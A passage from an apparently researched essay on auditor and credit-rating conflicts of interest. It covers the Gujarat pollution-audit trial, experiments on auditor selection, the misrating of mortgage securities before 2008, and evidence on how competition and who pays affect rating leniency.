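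The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, with no similar jump at control plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it, and something else could have changed at the start of the second year. Audit firms also reported more accurately at control plants if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, perhaps because they realized that the control plants could be back-checked too.

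The trial therefore doesn't refute Mandel's objection that random assignment gives certifiers no reason to work well, because Gujarat's assigned auditors also knew that somebody might repeat their measurements.

Laboratory experiments can more easily separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying it. Pensamiento and Valdés did this in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a study of the audits that large companies commission to check how responsibly their suppliers behave. Participants played firms or auditors. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm's practices were good or bad, then reported them as good or bad. A good report earned money for the firm, while an accurate one earned money for a charity. The auditor's fee was the same whatever the report. The table shows how often auditors gave a good report in the two studies.

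| Firm's role | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid the auditor | 74% | 69% |
| Paid the auditor only | 60% | 64% |
| Neither chose nor paid | 64% | 62% |

Payment alone made no detectable difference, but auditors were more lenient when the firm both chose and paid them, especially when the evidence pointed to bad practices. In Study 2, auditors who saw such evidence gave a good report 42% of the time if the firm had chosen and paid them, and about 20% of the time otherwise. The overall differences in Study 2 were small enough to be due to chance, although some became clearer after Pensamiento and Valdés adjusted for differences between participants.

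Firms that could choose their auditor also favoured auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time. This made leniency profitable. In Study 1, an auditor lost 50 tokens when passed over, but a wrong report carried only a 5% chance of losing 25. A purely selfish auditor would have given every firm a good report, but auditors still gave bad ones about a quarter of the time.

These results support the earlier argument that a flat fee does little harm if the certified party can't choose who gets it. However, Pensamiento and Valdés did not test firms that chose the auditor while someone else paid, so they can't say whether choice alone is harmful. Their firms also couldn't offer a bribe or a consulting contract, as a real client might.

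Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, ran experimental markets where they could directly observe failures of auditor independence. These failures were significantly less common when investors rather than managers hired and fired the auditor, and the markets as a whole produced more value. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports a similar benefit when a regulator appointed the auditor in an experiment with 81 Chinese auditors.

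By contrast, *Auditor Hiring Control* (2023) found that highly experienced auditors saw management as more powerful when it controlled hiring, but that those who saw it as more powerful were also more willing to challenge it. Perhaps an obvious threat to their independence put them on guard. This link between auditors' perceptions and their willingness to object is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of how often they approved bad accounts.

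### Bias without intent

Most of these reforms assume that a lenient auditor knows the truth and chooses not to report it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) argue in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that auditors may sincerely come to believe what suits their client, in which case the threat of punishment would do less to correct them.

Their first experiment involved 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five cases in which a company had stretched the accounting rules. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. No real client or fee was at stake, and the consent form had warned the auditors that the study was about independence and bias. (They had also recently come from Arthur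 Andersen, the firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, so they had reason to be careful.)

The second experiment tested whether people could set a client's interests aside when they were paid to be accurate. The 112 participants, who were not professional auditors, worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. They earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents still estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

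The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but they were $4.2 million below the professors'. A third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every agent a fixed fee and found a similar split. In it, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25% were right.

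Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents in the second experiment were paid. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gain and some the chance of future business. The form of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. This doesn't rule out an effect, because only 56 agents were split across six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each. The agents had also begun by helping one side in a negotiation, which an auditor isn't supposed to do, and some may have stuck to their public position to be consistent.

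In Pensamiento and Valdés, by contrast, auditors whom the firm had chosen did not rate it as more likely to be good, so they seem to have knowingly given good reports to firms they thought were probably bad. Auditors who felt an obligation to the firm were the most lenient when chosen. The two results may differ because Pensamiento and Valdés showed their auditors a set of plates, some of them damaged, which leaves less room for wishful thinking than a written description of a company.

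This also limits what we can learn from Gujarat about other kinds of certification. A college can check whether an auditor invented a chimney reading by returning with the same instrument, but no such instrument exists for judging whether a bond's rating was too generous or an AI developer's safety plan is good enough. It is hard to pay auditors for accuracy if nobody can establish the right answer soon afterwards. Random assignment and pooled fees may still help in these cases by weakening the auditor's tie to the client, but the Gujarat trial did not directly measure how much.

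### What became of the reform

The Gujarat regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's approval, which came in 2015. Software now assigns auditors across the state at random. According to J-PAL, factories pay a fixed price for their audits, so the scheme is still literally issuer-pays, but the factory no longer chooses the auditor or negotiates the fee.

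3ie found that, as of 2019, the regulator had not adopted the back-checks. Officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports themselves instead of sending academics to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

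Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports any re-measurement of the statewide audits, so the 80% reduction in false reports found in the trial may not hold for the scheme that followed. This omission is serious because a false reading just under the limit looks plausible on paper, and the trial needed back-checks to show how many were false.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms, but in 2019 they still let factories certify their own compliance. On 29 August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national rules that create a profession of registered environmental auditors, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The rules provide for random assignment of auditors, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that their success will also depend on the auditors' capacity and independence, on transparency and on credible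 enforcement.

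## Mortgage securities and their credit ratings before 2008

Researchers studying American mortgage securities found a partial substitute for Gujarat's back-checks. They compared published ratings with the output of an agency's own model, and after house prices fell they could see which securities failed. Congressional investigators also obtained the agencies' emails.

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, according to Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, suggests that the mass downgrades by Moody's and S&P, which began in July 2007, may have done more than any other single event to trigger the crisis.

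### From mortgages to AAA securities

A bank would buy, say, 1,000 mortgages of $200,000 each and place them in a trust. The trust sold residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which entitled investors to the borrowers' payments. It sold them in slices called tranches. Losses fell on the bottom tranche first and reached a higher one only after wiping out every tranche below it.

Suppose the bank divides this $200 million pool into a top tranche of $160 million, a middle one of $30 million and a bottom one of $10 million. If 12% of borrowers default and the trust recovers 60% of what they owe, it loses $9.6 million, all of which falls on the bottom tranche. The top tranche loses money only if total losses exceed $40 million, which at the same recovery rate would require more than half the borrowers to default.

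The protection that lower tranches give the top one is called subordination, and the rating agency decided how much an AAA rating required. The agency estimated how much the pool would lose in a severe housing slump, and the top tranche could be rated AAA only if the tranches below it were large enough to absorb that loss. Banks wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because AAA investors accepted less interest. If they accepted 5% and investors in the middle tranche wanted 7%, moving $4 million from the middle to the top would save $80,000 a year. S&P generally charged $40,000 to $135,000 to rate an entire RMBS deal, so the savings from a slightly more generous rating could soon cover the fee.

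Middle tranches were harder to sell, so banks pooled them from many RMBS deals and divided the pool into new tranches. The result was a type of collateralized debt obligation (CDO). The agencies rated most of it AAA even though it consisted of the riskier parts of other deals.

The justification for giving AAA ratings to parts of CDOs built from middle tranches was diversification. For example, a CDO might hold 100 middle tranches, each with a 10% chance of becoming worthless, and its AAA tranche might lose money only if more than 20 of them fail. If they fail independently, the chance of that is about 0.08%. But if there is a one-in-ten chance of a national fall in house prices, and each tranche has a 55% chance of failing in that case and a 5% chance otherwise, the AAA tranche loses money about 10% of the time, more than a hundred times as often. Each tranche's overall chance of failing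 is still 10%, so an agency could estimate that chance correctly for every tranche and still badly underestimate the CDO's risk by assuming that failures were independent.

### How a bank obtained its ratings

The bank sent details of the loans and its proposed tranches to one or more agencies. Each agency ran the deal through its model and told the bank roughly how much subordination it would require. A committee at each agency made the final decision and could depart from the model. Meanwhile, the bank could argue, swap some loans, resize the tranches or take the deal to another agency.

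The bank could shop among the agencies once it had these preliminary views. In GlobalCapital's *Moody's Warns Investors On Rating Shoppers*, an official at a rival agency acknowledged that a fair amount of shopping took place and said "Bankers don't care who rates the deal" if investors are comfortable. The official added that banks could realistically avoid Moody's only where both S&P and Fitch had strong reputations, as they did in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit).

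But investors often wanted more than one rating. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), a study of structured securities such as RMBS and CDOs, found that over 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies. When a deal needs two ratings and only three large agencies offer them, the bank can discard at most one. Whichever agency expects to be the strictest still faces pressure to relax its standards.

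Catering could enter when the committee departed from the model's result or, less visibly, when the agency revised the model itself.

Banks could also design deals to exploit flaws in a rating model. *Credit Rating Crisis* notes that banks engineered many of the new products to obtain high ratings, and that these ratings came from error-prone simulations. If a bank tries enough combinations of loans and tranches, it will tend to settle on those whose risks the model underestimates most. This could happen even with a single honest agency, whoever paid it, so it is distinct from shopping and catering.

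### What the official inquiries found

The SEC (2008) examined Moody's, S&P and Fitch for ten months and reported that none had comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs. The agencies did not always record why they departed from their models or who took part in a decision. They also monitored existing ratings less thoroughly than they assigned new ones, and did not always manage conflicts of interest properly. The SEC's chairman said the firms often cut corners when they were short of staff. These findings show that the agencies could have favoured clients, but not that they did. Where the reasons for departing from a model were not recorded, a later reader can't tell whether the analyst made an honest judgement or favoured the client.

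The Senate investigators published more direct evidence about motive. Their exhibits from the April 2010 hearing include an S&P email about losing a large mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P had required more subordination. Another email uses the term "Stockholm syndrome" for the agencies' attachment to the issuers who paid them. Tax Research UK's *Senate inquiry faults ratings agencies* (2010), which reproduces a *Financial Times* story, describes a banker who agreed to a fee while asking the agency to find some "middle ground" on the ratings.

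Former employees and journalists gave similar accounts. Froeba (2010), a former Moody's employee, testified that a manager at the firm quadrupled its share of the RMBS market by replacing nearly all the group's analysts with people willing to use a new method. Froeba took this episode from a newspaper account, but also described from inside the firm how analysts came to fear losing their jobs for identifying risks. The New York Times (2008), citing two anonymous sources, reported that Moody's changed a rating the day after the mortgage lender Countrywide complained that it was too tough, although no significant new information had appeared.

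These documents can't show how often such things happened, because investigators chose them from a very large number. In 2007, Moody's chief executive told his board that trends threatening the quality of ratings could "place the entire financial system at risk" (Insurance Journal, 2008). His warning is harder to dismiss, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate in a confidential briefing.

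Both congressional inquiries blamed the payment model as one of several causes. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the conflict of interest "one significant cause" and described a race to the bottom, but it also blamed inaccurate models, too few staff and rules that favoured highly rated securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave a similar list and added the absence of meaningful public oversight. It called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Four of its members dissented from the report (Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*). Frank Raiter, who led S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, also named several causes and put weak oversight first (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010).

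### What individual deals show

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, tested whether ratings followed the agencies' models despite the reported pressure, using 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the actual size of each AAA tranche with their estimate of the size implied by a leading agency's main model. In an earlier version of the paper, the actual AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied.

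The CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model received the largest adjustments, and CDOs with large adjustments suffered worse downgrades than the rest. Analysts may have known something that the model leaves out, such as the skill of the CDO's manager, or they may have distrusted extreme results and moved them towards the average. But if the adjustments had reflected better information, the CDOs that received large ones should have held up about as well as the rest. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down.

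Procedures also differed within the agency. If the staff who rated new CDOs had followed the procedures of the staff who monitored existing ones, about 20% of CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's key test. The staff rating new deals made the decisions that could win or lose the bank's business, but the two groups may have differed for other reasons.

Griffin and colleagues then asked whether shopping or catering fits the CDO data better. Under pure shopping, an investor should worry most about a tranche with one rating, because another agency may have refused it an AAA. A second AAA should be reassuring, and investors did pay extra for it. But AAA tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated defaulted more often than those with a rating from only one of them. This is the opposite of what pure shopping predicts. (Banks may have sought two ratings for the deals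 that investors already doubted, which could produce the same pattern.)

Moody's and S&P disagreed considerably about how likely a CDO's assets were to default together, and even about the quality of those assets, yet they usually approved AAA tranches of exactly the same size. An agency was also more likely to adjust its result upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This is what we would expect if the agencies were afraid of losing deals, since honest agencies with different assumptions should often have approved different sizes.

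In contrast to Griffin and colleagues, *Credit Rating Crisis* found a pattern consistent with ratings shopping. Among structured securities in general, tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if banks had discarded stricter opinions. That study looked at downgrades across many kinds of security and grade, while Griffin and colleagues looked at defaults among AAA tranches of CDOs, so both could be right. But if over 80% of tranches had several ratings, hiding the unfavourable ones can't explain most of the failure.

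If fees influenced ratings, the banks that brought the most business should have received the best treatment. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) compares large and small issuers of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2006. Large issuers got AAA ratings on a larger share of each deal, and their securities lost more value when the market fell. This difference was concentrated in securities from 2004 to 2006, the height of the boom. That fits the model of Bolton and colleagues, in which inflating ratings is more attractive when few investments fail.

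Large issuers may have had worse loans for reasons unrelated to their fees, but an agency that noticed this should have required more subordination from them, not less. The comparison also measures only any extra leniency that agencies gave large issuers, and would miss leniency they gave every paying client.

Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom*, studied subprime and other risky mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007. They found that agencies gave high ratings to a smaller share of a deal when its loans were riskier. But for a given level of risk, standards fell steadily from the start of 2005 to mid-2007. Deals with many low-documentation loans, where lenders had little proof of the borrower's income, did worse than their ratings implied throughout the study period. The agencies therefore seem to have underestimated the risk of such loans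 even before their standards fell.

### House prices, complexity and rules

The agencies said they had misjudged the housing market. According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, S&P responded to the Senate report by saying that "like many others, we did not foresee" how fast and how far housing would fall. The agencies' models did have little data on the new high-risk loans, and almost none on how such loans performed when prices stagnated or fell. They also underestimated how many loans would fail together. In the CDO example above, that last mistake alone multiplied the risk by more than a hundred.

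Banks and insurers that made the same mistake lost their own money. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the insurer AIG kept large amounts of exposure to the supposedly safest CDO tranches because, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, they "had believed their own models". By October 2008 they had written down $34.1 billion, $26.1 billion and $33.2 billion respectively. They are unlikely to have kept so much exposure if they had thought the AAA ratings were favours to paying clients. This is not conclusive, because a trader whose bonus depended on that year's deals might have kept it anyway. But an agency working for investors could easily have made the same mistake.

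But a shared error about house prices should have affected similar deals in a similar way. It doesn't explain why an agency adjusted its ratings to match a more lenient rival, or why large issuers got better treatment than small ones. It also doesn't easily explain falling standards for loans of the same measured risk, unless the agencies had become more optimistic about housing just as the boom peaked.

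Some of the error was also avoidable. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the agencies had early warnings about risky lending but did not spend enough on staff and better models, despite record revenue. When they revised their models in 2006 to predict larger losses, they did not retest the securities they had already rated. Raiter told a House committee in 2008 that S&P's mortgage group already rated more than 90% of deals, so a better model would not have added to its revenue. S&P therefore had little to gain from accuracy, which is a somewhat different incentive problem from the one critics of issuer-pays usually describe.

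The growing number and complexity of deals made the problem worse. The SEC found that the agencies had struggled with both since 2002. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, complexity leads honest agencies to disagree more, which makes shopping for ratings more rewarding. But honest disagreement can't explain AAA tranches of identical size. Complexity probably mattered more by letting agencies make adjustments that outsiders couldn't evaluate.

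A different explanation, the regulatory licence view, is that many buyers needed AAA ratings whether or not the ratings were accurate. Regulators had given ratings legal force since 1931, when they let American banks carry well-rated bonds at cost but required them to mark down the value of others. By the 2000s, a bank needed about $4 of its own capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities backed by the same mortgages. Rules for pension funds, insurers and securities firms also favoured or required high ratings. The Senate subcommittee concluded that these rules pressured agencies to inflate ratings so that regulated investors could buy the securities.

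A buyer in this position may even prefer an inflated rating. If two AAA securities count equally towards the rules, a fund that wants income will choose the riskier one if it pays more interest. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, a companion paper on large issuers, offers some evidence that investors suspected some AAA ratings were generous and bought the securities anyway. From 2004 to 2006, AAA tranches from large issuers paid higher yields at issue than similar tranches from small issuers. The gap between their yields and those on safer investments was about 10% wider, according to HousingWire's *NBER charges ratings agencies playing favorites*.

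Buyers did not discount ratings enough. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, found in preliminary work that the prices of subprime securities followed ratings more closely than the ratings' ability to predict defaults justified. Some buyers may have trusted the ratings, and others may have cared only whether the ratings satisfied the rules.

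Rules of this kind weaken the case for blaming the issuer-pays model. If investors had paid for ratings but still needed an AAA label to satisfy a regulator, they too would have favoured a lenient agency. But neither the rules nor the payment model explains the timing well. Standards began to fall in 2005, years after the main rules were in place, and issuer-pays was even older than the rules.

### How much the payment model explains

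The size of the failure is open to dispute. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* added up losses on RMBS up to 2013 and found that AAA securities had lost only 2.3% on average, and that subprime AAA securities had done particularly well. It describes the misrating of AAA securities as modest. This is compatible with the mass downgrades, because a downgrade reflects expected losses, and many securities downgraded to junk eventually repaid most of what they owed.

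But AAA is supposed to mean almost no risk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* lists Moody's benchmark for a ten-year AAA security as an expected loss of about 0.0055%. Even if a slump as bad as 2008 had only a one-in-ten chance, and AAA securities lost 2.3% in the slump and nothing otherwise, their expected loss would be 0.23%, about forty times the benchmark. The study also leaves out CDOs, where the ratings failed most severely. *Credit Rating Crisis* attributes 42% of the write-downs at financial institutions worldwide to CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities.

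The adjustments that Griffin and Tang measured are the most plausible result of pressure from clients. Without them, the average AAA tranche in the CDOs they studied would have been somewhat more than a tenth smaller. That is a lot of money, but far too little to explain why Moody's eventually downgraded most of the AAA ratings it gave mortgage securities in 2006. Most of that failure must have come from errors in the models, which an agency working for investors might also have made.

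This calculation probably understates the effect of having issuers pay for ratings, because it assumes that this arrangement did not influence the agencies' models. An agency that feared losing deals had a reason to postpone a stricter model, and the emails suggest that some staff considered this risk when thinking about rating criteria. No study has measured how different the models would have been if someone else had paid.

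Companies also paid the agencies for their own ratings, yet corporate ratings did not collapse on nearly the same scale in 2008, so the issuer-pays model was not enough by itself to ruin ratings. Mortgage securities were newer and harder to judge. A small number of banks arranged most of them, which made each bank a more valuable client than almost any single company. Moody's and S&P also each roughly quadrupled their annual revenue from rating RMBS and CDOs between 2002 and 2006, to about $260 million. Mathis and colleagues' model predicts lax ratings under similar conditions, when an agency depends heavily on fees from complex products.

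The issuer-pays model explains well why agencies adjusted ratings upward, matched lenient rivals and treated large issuers better. It explains less well why the collapse was so large. The belief that house prices would not fall everywhere at once contributed more to the damage, and banks that were risking their own money shared that belief with the agencies.

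## What happened when rating agencies gained rivals or changed who paid

Cases where an agency changed who paid it or gained a new rival, while other things stayed roughly the same, are better evidence about leniency than the collapse of 2008. Issuers were paying for almost every rating at the time of the collapse, so it can't be used to measure how much leniency came from their fees. Most of the differences researchers found were less than one notch, which is a single step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+.

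### Charging issuers instead of investors

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did so in 1974. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

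S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This lowered a bond's yield by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or, according to the published version by Jiang and colleagues, had lower credit quality.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same period and drew a more favourable conclusion. A company that pays an agency has a contract with it and may be more willing to share confidential information. Bonsall found that companies with more optimistic issuer-paid ratings later earned higher profits. Compared with agencies that charged investors, those that charged issuers also became more accurate and timely at predicting default.

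The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found could reflect leniency or better information. Weaker borrowers gain most from a lenient agency, but they may also gain most from showing an analyst their financial records. Better information should have lowered some ratings as well, unless companies mainly shared good news. So the switch seems to have raised ratings, but it is much less clear that it reduced their accuracy.

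### A rival that investors paid

Egan-Jones, a small agency, charged investors for its ratings when the large agencies were charging issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, examined how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones started rating it too. The data cover 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, according to a CFA Institute summary. After Egan-Jones arrived, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to Xia's separate estimate of each firm's chance of default. Share or bond prices also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, which suggests that investors learned more from them.

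S&P responded only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. It was more likely reacting to looking too generous by comparison than copying a better-informed rival, since copying should have led it to respond to higher ratings too. The evidence is weaker because Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. It may have picked companies that were already attracting attention, and S&P might have watched those more closely anyway.

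Egan-Jones had this effect even though its ratings were probably no more accurate than S&P's. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Neither issuer-paid nor investor-paid ratings were better overall. Investors also have interests of their own. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings leaned towards what suited their client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinize the rating.

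### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Fitch also competed with S&P and Moody's, but like them it charged issuers. A new management team recapitalized it in 1989, and it grew through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport.

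Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared S&P and Moody's ratings in industries where Fitch grew quickly with those in industries where it grew slowly. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, S&P and Moody's ratings were higher on average, equivalent to one firm in five being rated one notch higher. Controlling for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics reduced this to about one firm in nine. Ratings also became a poorer guide to bond yields.

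The most worrying result is that ratings predicted defaults less well when Fitch's share was high. In one version of the analysis, firms with speculative ("junk") ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Ratings shopping is an unlikely cause, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. An issuer could add Fitch but could not drop the other two. Becker and Milbourn think the older agencies had less future profit to protect, and so less reason to invest in accuracy. This is the mechanism in the opening example on economic models, where lower fees made honesty less worthwhile.

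Becker and Milbourn tested the alternative explanation that Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were going to deteriorate anyway. Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or borrowing. Accounting figures predicted defaults as well as before, so the rated firms had not become harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share alone, which excluded the influence of later events.

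Despite these checks, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings when it used a different correction for unobserved differences between industries. The original study calculated market shares from about 1.1 million bond ratings, but those shares varied only across two dozen industries and from year to year. That leaves far fewer independent comparisons than the number of ratings suggests, and makes the result sensitive to how one adjusts for industry.

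### A stricter entrant in insurance

Insurers also buy ratings, to reassure customers that they will be able to pay claims. For decades, nearly all of these ratings came from one agency, A.M. Best. S&P entered the business in the late 1980s and expanded its full ratings of property and liability insurers from 25 in 1992 to more than 250 by the end of the 1990s.

Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, tested how strict S&P was as a newcomer to rating insurers. They used insurers' accounts and later failures to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer that asked S&P for a rating was 56% less likely to fail than the average one rated by A.M. Best. Yet the two agencies' average ratings were about the same, so S&P required a lower risk of insolvency for a similar rating.

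When both agencies rated the same insurer, they agreed 57.7% of the time. S&P gave the lower rating in 38.3% of cases and the higher one in 4.0%. These comparisons include only insurers that chose to approach S&P, presumably because they expected to do well. After adjusting for that choice, Doherty and colleagues estimate that S&P was stricter by 0.43 of a grade, on a scale with four broad grades. The exact figure depends on how they used the verbal descriptions of each grade to match the agencies' scales.

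The safest insurers had a good reason to pay for a stricter rating, much as sellers of the best items in Lizzeri's model move to a certifier that reveals more. Insurers that were safer than others with the same A.M. Best grade were more likely to seek a rating from S&P.

A.M. Best may have responded to S&P's entry by revealing more about insurers' risk. In 1992 it split its top grade in two. Insurers in the new upper grade had an average failure risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.27% in the lower one. Doherty and colleagues acknowledge that the timing alone does not prove S&P's entry caused the split.

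### Why one rival brought stricter ratings and another did not

Becker and Milbourn's bond study looked at how the established agencies responded to a newcomer, while the insurance study by Doherty and colleagues looked mainly at how strict the newcomer was. A strict newcomer could in principle operate alongside established agencies that were becoming lax. But the newcomers also differed in strictness. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch, the newcomer in the bond study, rated bonds about 0.2 notches more generously than its rivals rated the same bonds.

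The most convincing explanation is that insurers and bond issuers wanted different things from a rating. No rule required insurers to have an S&P rating, so those that bought one were mostly trying to stand out. Bond issuers often needed to clear a threshold. Before July 2005, an important bond index classified a bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings. If one agency gave BBB− (just investment grade) and the other BB+ (just junk), the bond counted as junk. The index then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings, so a BBB− from Fitch could move the bond to investment grade. An issuer in that position wants a rating above the threshold and has little use for a more precise one.

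The number of rivals may also matter. The market for insurance ratings went from one agency to two, while the market for corporate bond ratings went from two large agencies to three. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation works best with modest competition. S&P also had a large bond-rating business to protect when it entered insurance, which may have made it more careful. There are too few cases of entry to tell how much each difference contributed.

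Egan-Jones fits the explanation based on clients. It did not need issuers' business, so it could give them low ratings without losing the clients who paid it.

### Commercial mortgages and the return of shopping

Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) provide a more direct test. They bundle loans on property such as offices, hotels and shopping malls, and work much like the residential deals described earlier. Cohen and Manuszak (2013), in *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market*, found that between 2002 and 2007, agencies required less protection from junior tranches when Fitch had a larger market share or was more likely to be hired for the deal.

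Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied new agencies that began rating structured products after the 2008 crisis, when the established agencies had a terrible reputation and stood to earn little from inflating ratings. The new agencies still gave higher ratings than the established ones. The established agencies may also have become more generous as the new ones gained business, though Flynn and Ghent call this evidence only suggestive.

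Banks had also resumed shopping for ratings. ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) reports that they avoided Moody's after it demanded more protection in the riskiest tranches, and hired agencies with easier requirements. The smaller agencies DBRS and Kroll gained business around 2013 and 2014, and some investors complained that their ratings were too generous.

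A mistake at S&P let researchers see how an agency behaves after losing clients. In July 2011, after investors asked about its methods, S&P found that it had been calculating a key measure in conflicting ways. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close. For more than a year afterwards, no bank hired S&P to rate "fusion" deals, a common type of CMBS that mixes large and small loans. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, compared S&P's ratings before and after this episode with Moody's and Fitch's ratings of the same tranches.

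The 2016 version of the study, *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, reports that S&P agreed with the other two agencies on every fusion tranche they rated in common from the start of 2008 until the mistake. After S&P issued new criteria in September 2012, its ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher than theirs on average. The gap was about a fifth to a quarter of a notch without the tranches that every agency rated AAA. It appeared in large deals and deals from major issuers, but not in small deals. S&P's ratings of other kinds of CMBS, where it had not lost its clients, did not change in this way.

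S&P won back part of its lost business. The new criteria probably mattered. Banks may have chosen S&P for the deals where its preliminary view was most generous, but they could have done that before 2011 too, when there was no gap. Baghai and Becker can't rule out that S&P also offered lower fees or better terms.

A change in municipal bond ratings offers better evidence that agencies benefit from rating more generously. In 2010 Moody's and Fitch moved their municipal ratings onto a different scale, which raised many ratings even though the borrowers were no safer. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* (Beatty, Gillette and colleagues, 2019) found that both agencies then earned higher fees and gained market share.

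In January 2015 the SEC punished S&P for its conduct in the CMBS market, including misleading statements about its methods. S&P paid the SEC about $58 million, and the regulator barred it from rating fusion deals for a year. Banks had worried about losing S&P. Financial Advisor reported in December 2014 that S&P had rated 75% of that year's single-borrower deals, and that analysts at the bank Nomura expected fewer such deals without it because Moody's and Fitch required more protection.

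### Reforms after 2008

The most ambitious American reform proposal would have stopped banks from choosing which agency rated their products. In May 2010 the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a board assign an agency to give each new structured product its first rating. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea, then introduce this system unless it found a better one. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but it never set up an assignment system.

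The United States has therefore never tested Gujarat's factory-audit reforms in bond ratings. Like Mandel, Lucas (2023) doubts in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would be enough to make them accurate. Regulators would also have to judge the assigned agencies by evidence that arrives slowly, such as defaults, because they would have nothing as quick as Gujarat's back-checks.

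Disclosure rules have gone further since 2010 by requiring a bank that hires an agency to rate a structured product to offer the same information to other agencies, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. In principle, this recreates the pressure that Egan-Jones put on S&P. But Egan-Jones had subscribers to pay for its ratings, while an agency that publishes an unsolicited rating earns no fee from the deal, and a low rating may offend a bank that could hire it next time.

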